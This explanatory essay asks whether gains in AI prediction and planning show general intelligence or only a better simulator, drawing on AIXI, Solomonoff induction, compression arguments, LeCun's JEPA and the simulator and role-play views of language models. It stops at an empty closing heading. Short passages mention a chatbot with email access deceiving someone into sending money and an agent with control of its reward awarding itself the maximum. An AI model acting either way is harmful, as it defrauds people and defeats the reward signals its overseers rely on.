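# Do better prediction and planning show general intelligence, or only a stronger internal simulator?

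## What prediction, planning, world models and general intelligence mean

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a program's approximation of how an environment changes and how actions affect those changes. Researchers train world models on video, text, games and robot recordings, and use them to forecast events and to plan. A program that forecasts and plans better than its predecessor may be on its way to general intelligence, meaning roughly competence well beyond its training, or it may only have become a more accurate simulator of its training material.

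Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply the term to video generators, to learned simulators and to systems that predict observations and actions together. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works that is not yet peer reviewed, describes the practical problem this creates. A vision researcher may grade a world model by how realistic its frames look, while a colleague who trains game-playing programs grades it by whether the program plays better. Both can report strong progress, but their results can't be compared.

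### A robot in a row of rooms

A small example shows how most of these terms differ. A robot has to get two rooms to the right within three moves. The command "move right" works with probability 0.8; when it fails, the robot stays where it is. The robot could also take another route, which works with probability 0.85.

A *predictor* takes past observations and gives probabilities for what comes next. It needs no goal. Suppose a program watches the robot for a month, and the operator sends the command in five of every eight minutes. The robot advances in half of all minutes (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), and the program learns that figure. The figure is an excellent forecast, but it combines how often the operator sends the command with how reliably the wheels respond. If the operator starts sending the command every minute, the forecast fails, although nothing about the robot has changed.

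The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, written P(next state | state, action). For example, if moving right takes an agent to the next room 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is, then P(next room | this room, move right) is 0.8 and P(this room | this room, move right) is 0.2. A *world model* is an approximation of the transition function that a system holds or encodes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and adds the requirement that every estimated probability lie within a stated distance of the true one. A model that estimates the 0.8 as 0.7 is still a world model, with an error of 0.1.

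Run forward, a world model becomes a *simulator*: it produces possible futures. If each move works with probability p, at least two of three attempts work with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

where the first term covers exactly two successes and the second covers three. At p = 0.8 the sum is 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896. A simulator stops there, with a number. *Planning* means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences against a goal, and here it consists of setting 0.896 beside 0.85 and taking the row of rooms.

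An *agent* is a system that acts towards a goal, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on that goal and what it has seen. A policy may or may not contain a planner. An engineer could write the rule "if there are two rooms to go and three moves left, move right", and on this task the robot would do as well as a planner without storing the figure 0.8. Chu and colleagues also put the planner, policy and reward outside the world model. In their example, a weather emulator can simulate the atmosphere over many steps without a planner.

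Now let the model be wrong by various amounts.

| Chance per move in the model | Computed chance via the rooms | Route chosen | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.784 | the other route | 0.85 |
| 0.79 | 0.886 | the rooms | 0.896 |
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.896 | the rooms | 0.896 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | the rooms | 0.896 |

With an estimate of 0.70, the planner computes 0.784, which is less than 0.85, and wrongly picks the other route. Its choice falls short of the best available chance by about 5%. (Richens and colleagues describe agents by a limit on this shortfall, the *failure rate*, written δ.) The planner picks correctly once the estimate exceeds about 0.756, so improving it from 0.79 to 0.80 makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change the decision. In the last row, the estimate of 0.95 is further from the truth than 0.70 but leads to the right choice.

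Whether an error in the model changes the robot's choice depends on the goal and the alternatives. If the robot is allowed four moves, it chooses correctly even with the 0.7 model, which gives a 0.916 chance of success. If the other route's chance of success rises to 0.89, the robot chooses wrongly even with the 0.79 model. For a single task, then, a fall in forecast error may help a great deal or not at all. An agent with many different goals faces more of these close choices, so more of its model's errors will lead it to choose wrongly.

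### Two uses of "world model"

In the robot example, a world model predicts how the state will change. Other research uses "world model" for a representation of only the present state, such as an internal signal that tracks which room the robot is in but doesn't predict what "move right" will do. *WorldFoundry* (2026), which proposes shared infrastructure for the field, calls tracking the present state "state inference" and predicting change "forward simulation".

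Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the most careful definition of the state-only sense. Their example is a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. By their definition, the network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activity to the robot's position in a floor plan. Researchers look for such a function by *probing*, which means training it on the network's internal activity and checking how well it recovers the position. Li and colleagues add that the network has not learned a model if an equally simple function can recover the position directly from the camera images, because the information was then already in the data. They leave the effects of actions to future work.

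They also refuse to infer a model from good performance. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues use "model" in the other sense, to mean a predictive model that an agent can plan with, which they explicitly contrast with representations of the state alone.

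People who confuse the two meanings of "world model" misunderstand each other. One researcher probes a network, finds that it encodes the robot's position, and concludes that it has a world model. Another tests whether the same network can predict the effect of an unusual command, gets nonsense, and concludes that it has none. Both findings can be correct. Li and colleagues report seeing heated arguments of this sort in which nobody could tell what the disagreement was. They add that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "world models", which made the phrase popular, do not necessarily contain a world model under Li and colleagues' definition.

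*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) also distinguishes world models by purpose. Some are built to understand the present situation, and others to predict what follows. A video generator may produce convincing futures but lose track of an object as soon as it passes behind another, which makes it a bad guide for a robot arm. A model that produces very poor images may still extract exactly the facts that matter for a decision. The team gives understanding priority and treats prediction as a way to support it. But to plan, a system needs to know both the current situation and how each action would change it.

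### From Craik's small-scale model to video generators

The idea of an internal model is older than the field. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by imitating the processes it is about. He divided it into three steps: translating an external process into words, numbers or other symbols; reasoning from these to other symbols; and translating the results back into events, as when someone builds a bridge to a design. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise.

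Craik used "model" to mean any physical system whose parts stand in relations similar to those of the process it imitates, even if it looks nothing like that process. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum matches the level of the sea. He concluded that prediction is not unique to minds, but added that the flexibility and versatility of mental prediction are hard to imitate, and that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object. Both sides of the present dispute can therefore find support in the same chapter. The tide predictor forecasts very well but can do nothing else, so it cannot use its model to choose among actions as an organism does.

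Computer scientists turned the proposal into programs through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "world model" to an early design by Schmidhuber, a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the early 1990s, combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. In this approach, called *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of how its environment responds and practises on both the model and the environment. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could do all its training inside simulations generated by its own learned model. DeepMind's MuZero then reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to the rules, using a learned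 model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. A model of this kind for the robot could leave out the colour of the walls.

Among recent systems, OpenAI's Sora generates video, and Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments that respond to a user's actions. According to Zidan and colleagues, OpenAI's presentation of Sora as a world simulator started an argument over whether it is one. Language models learn from text by predicting the next word or word-part. Zhu points out that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may also implicitly train a model of how situations change. Quanta Magazine lists the prominent researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among those who consider world models essential for building AI.

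### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence can mean success across many goals. Richens and colleagues treat an agent as general if it stays within a set failure rate on a large range of goals, including ordered sequences of up to n sub-goals, where n is the *goal depth*. It can also mean how quickly a system learns new skills. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes this as using prior knowledge to handle novel tasks efficiently. A third meaning is breadth across human abilities, where a system is general if it can do most of what people can do with their minds.

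A system can fit one meaning of general intelligence without fitting the others. For example, a robot that can run every possible errand in one building succeeds at many goals, but it might need a year to learn a second building, and it cannot read.

### The two readings, and the steps between them

The *general-intelligence reading* is the claim that gains in prediction and planning are evidence of an ability that extends to goals, domains and rules outside the system's training. The *simulator reading* is the claim that such gains show only a more accurate model of what the training covered, and do not extend beyond it. The two are not mutually exclusive by definition, since a generally intelligent system may well contain a simulator, as Craik's organism does. They differ over what an observer can justifiably infer from an improvement. That inference has three steps, each of which can fail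 separately.

**From accurate prediction to a world model.** The program that learned 0.5 from a month of watching predicts well but has no estimate of the command's effect. Chu and colleagues describe a test that would reveal this gap. It runs a model twice from the same state, changes one action, and measures whether the predicted futures diverge in a way that matters for the task. They report that current evaluations give this test markedly less attention than output quality. Much of the dispute over language models concerns this step from prediction to a world model. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts two views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained on text acquires a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. Critics such as Subbarao Kambhampati attribute the success of these models largely to "approximate retrieval"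 from memorised text. Even if Sutskever is right, the inference to general intelligence requires two more steps.

**From a world model to planning.** A world model does not choose actions, as the weather emulator shows, and a system may encode the right probabilities without using them to decide what to do. A model that is accurate for one move may also be inaccurate over many. If the chance of success on each move is 0.8, a model that puts it at 0.79 is off by just over 1% for a single move but understates the chance of twenty successes in a row by about 22%. Chu and colleagues therefore reserve the word "simulator" for models whose forecasts remain usable over many steps, respond sensibly to changed actions and obey the laws of the domain. A good choice does not prove that a system planned, because the engineer's stored rule produces the same choice.

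**From planning to general ability.** A good argument for this step is Oh's observation that a world model separates how the environment works from what the agent is trying to do, so the agent can take on a new goal without relearning the environment. The robot can use the same 0.8 whether it has three moves or two. With two, the route through the rooms succeeds with probability 0.64, so the planner switches to the other route. This is generality over goals, but only within one building. To cover different environments, Zhu adds a term to the transition function, P(next state | state, action, environment), and assumes that nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Success where the rules differ from those of training is called *transfer*, and a more accurate estimate for the old environment does not provide it. Suppose someone polishes the floor and "move right" now works only 60%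 of the time. A robot that keeps planning with 0.79 will choose the rooms and succeed with probability 0.648, while the other route would still succeed with probability 0.85 if its floor has not been polished. The robot's planning is sound, but it needs to notice that its forecasts have begun to fail and revise the model, a capacity that Chu and colleagues place on a separate level above simulation.

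## The case that prediction and planning together make general intelligence

Unlike the robot on the polished floor, a hypothetical agent could learn to forecast any environment from its own experience there. It would choose every action by comparing the forecast consequences, replan when given a new goal, and correct its model when the floor changed. If such an agent is possible, prediction and planning are enough for general intelligence, and a system that improves at both may be moving towards general intelligence.

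Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg formulated this view mathematically. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, still places "Universal AI", the theory of an ideal agent that predicts and plans, at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor in 1964. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives it a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs count most. A program stays in play as long as its output begins with the data seen so far. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the total weight in play as

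M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

where x is the data so far. The probability that y comes next is M(xy) / M(x), the share of this weight that belongs to programs which continue with y.

Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1, 1 and only three programs reproduce them. A 3-bit program prints 1 forever, a 5-bit program prints one more 1 and changes later, and a 6-bit program prints 0 next. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, so the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. A 0 would rule out the first two programs and leave only the third.

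This predictor comes with a limit on its total error. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound

Σ (1 − probability given to the symbol that came) ≤ K × ln 2

where the sum runs over the whole sequence, even an infinite one. When the symbols are only 0 and 1, a wrong guess means that the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so every wrong guess uses up at least 0.5 of the total. The number of wrong guesses therefore cannot exceed 2 × ln 2 × K, or about 1.39K. For a sequence with a 100-bit program that means at most 138 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. A similar bound covers random sources, provided some program can compute their probabilities: the expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones stays below K × ln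 2 plus a constant, where K is now the length of the shortest program for the probabilities.

These bounds don't depend on a training range. If the rule changes after a million symbols, and the change takes 20 bits to describe, the limit on mistakes rises by about 28. A predictor of this kind still needs data from the new situation, but it can learn to forecast any computable situation.

### AIXI

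An agent must choose actions as well as make predictions. It can use decision theory to choose them if it knows the probabilities of its environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) replaced those probabilities with Solomonoff's mixture and named the resulting agent AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The programs in the mixture now take the agent's actions as input, and a program remains in the mixture if it outputs the percepts that followed them.

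Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward under this mixture. Written out for one step, the rule is to take the action a with the largest V(h, a), where

V(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) × Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [γₜ × r + Γₜ₊₁ × max_b V(hae, b)]

- h is the history of actions and percepts so far, and a is the action under consideration.
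- ξ(e | h, a) is the probability, according to the mixture, that percept e follows if the agent takes action a. The sum runs over all possible percepts.
- r is the reward contained in e, between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the importance of a reward at time t, and usually shrinks as t grows. Γₜ adds up these weights from time t onwards, and dividing by it keeps V between 0 and 1.
- max_b V(hae, b) is the value of the best next action b, once a and e have joined the history. The agent computes it with the same formula one step later, and so on into the future.

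All the prediction is in the factor ξ, and the planning is in the nested maximum. The playground slide example in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows why planning matters. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle for a much larger one. Over the first two cycles, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom forever, even if its forecasts are all perfect.

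### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

To argue that AIXI is intelligent, and not merely good at collecting rewards, Legg and Hutter needed a definition. They surveyed those of psychologists and extracted a common core: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over environments μ

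V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The sum covers every environment that a program can compute and that keeps total reward within that limit. Legg and Hutter point out that physicists know of no law of nature that a program can't compute. The formula needs no separate term for goals, because each environment determines what earns a reward.

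The weight 2^(−K(μ)) expresses Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend it with an intelligence test question in which people must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. They consider the preference for 10 part of what people mean by intelligence.

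AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, has a very low one because it can only play chess, which carries little weight in the formula. If somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still play well, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue. A gain in one environment raises the score by the size of the gain times the weight of that environment, so a model's score barely rises when it gets better at forecasting a single domain. On this definition, better prediction and planning show general intelligence to the extent that the improvement extends to many environments.

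Suppose the scoring covers two environments, one with K = 2 and the other with K = 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125.

| | Expected reward in the first | Expected reward in the second | Score with K = 2 and 5 | Score with K = 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.241 |

Agent A leads by 0.228 to 0.153. Swapping the two program lengths, as in the last column, puts B ahead by 0.241 to 0.053, although neither agent has changed.

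### The choice of reference machine

The swap is possible because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A rule that takes two bits on one computer may take five on another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. For Solomonoff's predictor, this adds at most a constant number of mistakes, which is why theorists usually regard it as harmless. In the measure of intelligence, however, K is in the exponent of each weight. The three-bit changes in the example multiply one weight by eight and divide the other by eight, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

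Leike and Hutter proved that the consequences for AIXI can be much worse. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a machine that favours a world which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose the initial weights favour this world over the normal mixture by ten to one. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI follows any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.1. Experience never corrects the mistake, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy.

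In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence, but it follows a policy that gets only every third bit right. It scores one third, while random guessing would score one half on average. By choosing the universal Turing machine, Leike and Hutter can also make AIXI's intelligence score close to the lowest possible, or make the score of an agent that does nothing close to the highest. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

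The result shows that AIXI can do worse than choosing actions at random, even though it learns to forecast correctly the consequences of the actions it takes and plans optimally given its beliefs. Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the data that the predictor receives, while a planner also needs forecasts for the actions it does not take. Accurate forecasts of an agent's own experience are therefore not enough to show that it can forecast what those other actions would bring.

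Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine can change the ranking of agents. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for agents that do well in many environments. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to translate easily into a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard.

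A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the best available, whichever machine defines the weights. However, BayesExp must try actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the convergence criterion by falling into a trap, where its performance is poor but no action can improve it.

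Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth will do better here than AIXI, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. A specialist can therefore be the better choice for any particular job, but Legg and Hutter could accept this and keep their definition of generality.

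### Computability and reward

No program can compute K for every string, so nobody can run AIXI or calculate an exact intelligence score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, and few would give up that definition because they can only check for finitely many regularities. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximate version of the measure for practical use.

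Hutter constructed AIXItl, a computable variant of the AIXI agent that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. He proved that it is more intelligent, in his formal sense, than any other agent within the same limits. But its computation time grows as t × 2^l, and at l = 100 the factor 2^l is already about 10^30. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) objected that scaled-down versions worked only on very simple toy problems. He prefers a definition of intelligence that counts how efficiently a system uses its resources. Legg and Hutter reject including efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and reason like a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person.

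Legg and Hutter have a good case as a matter of definition. But the objection still applies to conclusions about real systems, because a proof that unlimited computation over all programs produces general intelligence does not show that a neural network with limited memory and data comes anywhere near it.

The other standing objection is that AIXI is given its rewards, whereas an animal or a person has to work out what is worth pursuing. Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal because it is the simplest way to tell an agent how well it is doing without assuming that it understands language. They admit that an agent with full control over its reward would award itself the maximum, and suggest that a more accurate framework would place a separate goal system between agent and environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes the dependence on rewards by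 defining optimal behaviour for a broad class of utility functions, which assign a value to a whole history, but somebody still has to supply the utility function. That is a serious gap in a theory of minds, but a smaller one here, because the general-intelligence reading concerns what a system can do, not where its goals come from.

More fundamentally, Goertzel suspects that prediction and reward may be the wrong concepts for minds far above the human level, which might not even experience time as linear. He calls this speculation and gives no example of a task on which such a mind would succeed without predicting anything.

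### The argument from compression

Solomonoff's predictor is an ideal, but Ilya Sutskever applies a similar idea to models that companies train. He claims that a network trained on text acquires a usable representation of the world that produced the text. The background to this claim is a connection between prediction and compression, which *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability p, that symbol can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a symbol with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015. A better predictor of a text is therefore also a better compressor of it.

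Suppose a text lists all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. Each product has up to six digits, at 3.3 bits per digit, so a table of them takes roughly 16 million bits, or two megabytes. A long-multiplication program of a few hundred characters can produce them all. A predictor without room for the table can become accurate only by learning something like long multiplication. It can then also multiply four-digit numbers, even though the text has no examples of this. In this way, having to compress the training data could give a predictor abilities that extend beyond that data.

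Ordinary text, the argument continues, records people calculating, arguing, making plans and describing events. Grammar and word frequencies help predict some of it, but the rest depends on what the writers knew and how the events unfolded, so predicting text well enough requires a model of what produced it. This conclusion depends on limited storage, because a model large enough to store a table of answers has less need for the procedure that generates them. It also depends on the word "enough", which lets a defender attribute any failure to prediction that was not yet good enough.

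Researchers proposed compression as a test of intelligence long before today's language models. Matthew Mahoney suggested in 1999 that it could replace the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. A system that compressed dialogue extremely well would have to estimate which replies are probable at each point, and could use those estimates to converse. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, initially rewarded the compression of a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. In 2007 Legg and Hutter estimated that the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, compared with about 1 bit for people.

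Later evidence came from language models. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports that researchers found a linear relation between how well models compress text and how well they score on benchmarks, and that others confirmed it across several model families and subjects. The paper questions whether the relation holds for program code, which earlier work had treated as just another kind of language despite its strict syntax. By August 2026, compression was an established way to evaluate models and select their training data, according to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*.

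Model size might explain some of the correlation between compression and capability. *Compression Hacking* (2025) measures compression by the geometry of models' internal representations, not by file size. Its basic measure had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the number of parameters across all the models tested. A refined version had a correlation of only 0.430 with size but 0.917 with overall capability, which suggests that compression, at least when measured this way, is more than a proxy for size.

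Even a perfect correlation between prediction and benchmark scores would not settle whether a model has general intelligence or is only a better simulator. Benchmarks consist largely of questions in words or code, the kind of material the models learned to predict, so a more accurate simulator of text should do better on them even if its ability extends no further. Multiplying four-digit numbers correctly after seeing only three-digit ones would be better evidence of general intelligence, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

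Legg and Hutter were cautious about compression tests of intelligence. They reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose intelligence, and noted that a young child's knowledge of how to deal with the world would help little in compressing an encyclopaedia. They also wrote, about tests that require only predictions or answers, that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

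### LeCun's case for predicting the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, also puts prediction and planning at the centre of intelligence, but he thinks language models predict the wrong thing. He aims for human-level intelligence and denies that any intelligence is truly general. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he grants that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

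LeCun's alternative is that a model should predict the consequences of actions in an abstract representation that leaves out the noise in its sensor data, as The News outlines in *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

The first part addresses the problem of the program that learned 0.5, a number that mixed the operator's habits with the wheels' reliability. The same problem arises for a text predictor, because what people write about depends on both what they choose to do and what happens when they do it. A model that takes the action as an input, as AIXI's ξ(e | h, a) does, can learn the 0.8 that a planner needs.

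The second part departs from AIXI, which forecasts every percept in full. A camera on the robot records flickering lights and passing shadows as well as the room, and predicting every pixel would use most of the model's capacity on details that are unpredictable or irrelevant to the route. To address this, LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. A JEPA model converts observations into lists of numbers and learns to predict the numbers for a missing or future part instead of its pixels, so training can discard unpredictable details. Legg and Hutter's theory offers some support for this approach. They observe that a model that ignores much of an environment can still lead to optimal actions if the ignored parts do not affect the reward. However, a detail that is irrelevant to the current goal may matter for a later one.

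Defenders of language models can answer the first part of LeCun's argument with Zhu's point that a text predictor may learn about the consequences of actions from people's accounts of what they did. The argument holds only if reading such accounts is a poor substitute for observation, which remains an empirical question.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build these models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, AMI then had neither a product nor a research result in its own name. The closest it had to a result was VL-JEPA, a model for images and language that LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI had published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, VL-JEPA reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models of its kind on visual understanding while needing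 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This supports the claim that abstract prediction is efficient, but it doesn't test planning, because understanding an image doesn't involve forecasting what an action will do.

In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) presented new preprints from LeCun's circle as support for what JEPA models learn to predict, but also as evidence that current models remain brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

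## The case that a better predictor is only a better simulator

Sutskever and LeCun disagree about what a model should predict, but both treat better prediction as progress towards intelligence. The opposing case starts from the fact that training rewards a model for matching the distribution of its data, meaning how often each continuation follows each beginning. A model that does this can reproduce the behaviour of the many characters and processes behind the data. The goals and abilities an observer sees may then belong to what the model reproduces, and not to the model. On this view, better prediction shows only that the model is a more faithful simulator.

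### What training on prediction rewards

Suppose a collection of text contains many answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Canberra, the correct answer, makes up 70% of them and Sydney 30%. A language model in training gives Canberra a probability q and pays a penalty of −log₂ of whatever probability it gave to the answer that came. Its average penalty is

−0.7 × log₂ q − 0.3 × log₂(1 − q)

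The penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 would be closer to the truth about Australia but would have a penalty of 2.00 bits. Training therefore pushes q towards how often people write "Canberra".

Now suppose the writers come in two equally common types. Careful writers get geography questions right 95% of the time and careless ones 45%, which averages to 70%. If the text shows that a writer has just got another geography question wrong, the writer is eleven times as likely to be careless as careful, and the best prediction for Canberra falls to 49%. After a right answer, it rises to 79%. So the same model can answer well or badly, depending on the text that precedes the question.

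In this example, a model can reproduce careful writers without sharing their wish to be right, but it can't reproduce their answers unless it has somehow stored which city is the capital. The argument therefore needs to distinguish goals, which can belong to the character alone, from the knowledge and skill that produce correct answers, which have to be somewhere in the system.

### The simulator and what it simulates

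The best-known version of the argument is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture. It begins with how people use a language model to generate text. The model gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces text of any length.

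janus compares the model to a law of physics and the text to the things that evolve under it. The law is the *simulator*, and the characters and events are *simulacra*. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, the rules correspond to the simulator, and a "glider", a pattern that travels across the grid, corresponds to a simulacrum. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course. janus thinks people make that mistake when they take one chatbot answer as a measure of the model behind it.

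The essay's main claim, the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor therefore need not simulate more skilled agents. If it is given a record of beginners' chess, for example, it will predict the players' blunders more accurately.

janus argues against seeing the model as an agent whose goal is to predict text. Such an agent would try to make its text easier to predict, for example by steering conversations towards repetition. During training, however, a GPT model (one of OpenAI's language models, or another of that type) never generates text that becomes its own input. Training scores each prediction against a fixed document, so it can't reward steering. This is a good argument about what training rewards, but it doesn't rule out that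 a model acquires some other goal by accident, which janus lists as an open question.

*Simulators* denies that GPT is an agent, but janus thinks prediction may produce general intelligence or its foundation, so the essay supports the simulator reading less than its title suggests. One piece of evidence is the Decision Transformer, which learned from random sequences of actions and could then perform as well as the best methods for learning from recorded data. A predictor can learn from poor examples how actions lead to results, and use this to produce something better than any of the examples.

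The simulator reading has more support when the training data cover only some conditions. Many different laws may then fit the data equally well and disagree everywhere else, so even a perfect score on the training data would not show which law a model has learned.

### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied the argument to chatbots. A chatbot's conversation begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. Shanahan and colleagues call this role play, but they add that the model keeps a spread of characters that fit the conversation so far, like the mixture of careful and careless writers, and is not fixed to one in advance.

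They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to "think of" an object only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object, but if the user regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can talk about its plan without having one.

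But the game tests one way of running the model. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the chatbot could record an object in a hidden monologue at the start. Many chatbots now write hidden reasoning before they reply, where they can store a choice and keep to it.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, but they warn against taking comfort in this. If a chatbot with access to email deceives someone into sending money, that person loses the money even if the program was only playing a swindler. Likewise, if a program playing an engineer finds the fault in a circuit, the owner can use that finding to repair it.

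### Searle's rainstorm and the reply from arithmetic

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument that simulating a process need not reproduce it. He observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything. In his main example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match Chinese symbols with others. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker is replying. Since the person in the room still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

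Critics reply that whether simulating a process amounts to carrying it out depends on what the process produces. A calculation can't produce water, as rain does, but it can produce a number, so a program that simulates a clerk multiplying 123 by 456 and prints 56,088 has done the multiplication. Solving a problem is more like multiplication than rain, so a simulated problem-solver that finds the solution has solved the problem.

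This reply is convincing for the present question, because Searle was concerned with understanding rather than ability and could accept that every answer from the room was correct. But the reply requires the simulation to produce an actual solution, not just the appearance of one, so someone has to check the work. A novelist can write that a mathematician proved a famous conjecture without supplying the proof, and a model that predicts novels scores well for predicting the same sentence.

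### Block's table and Mitchell's heuristics

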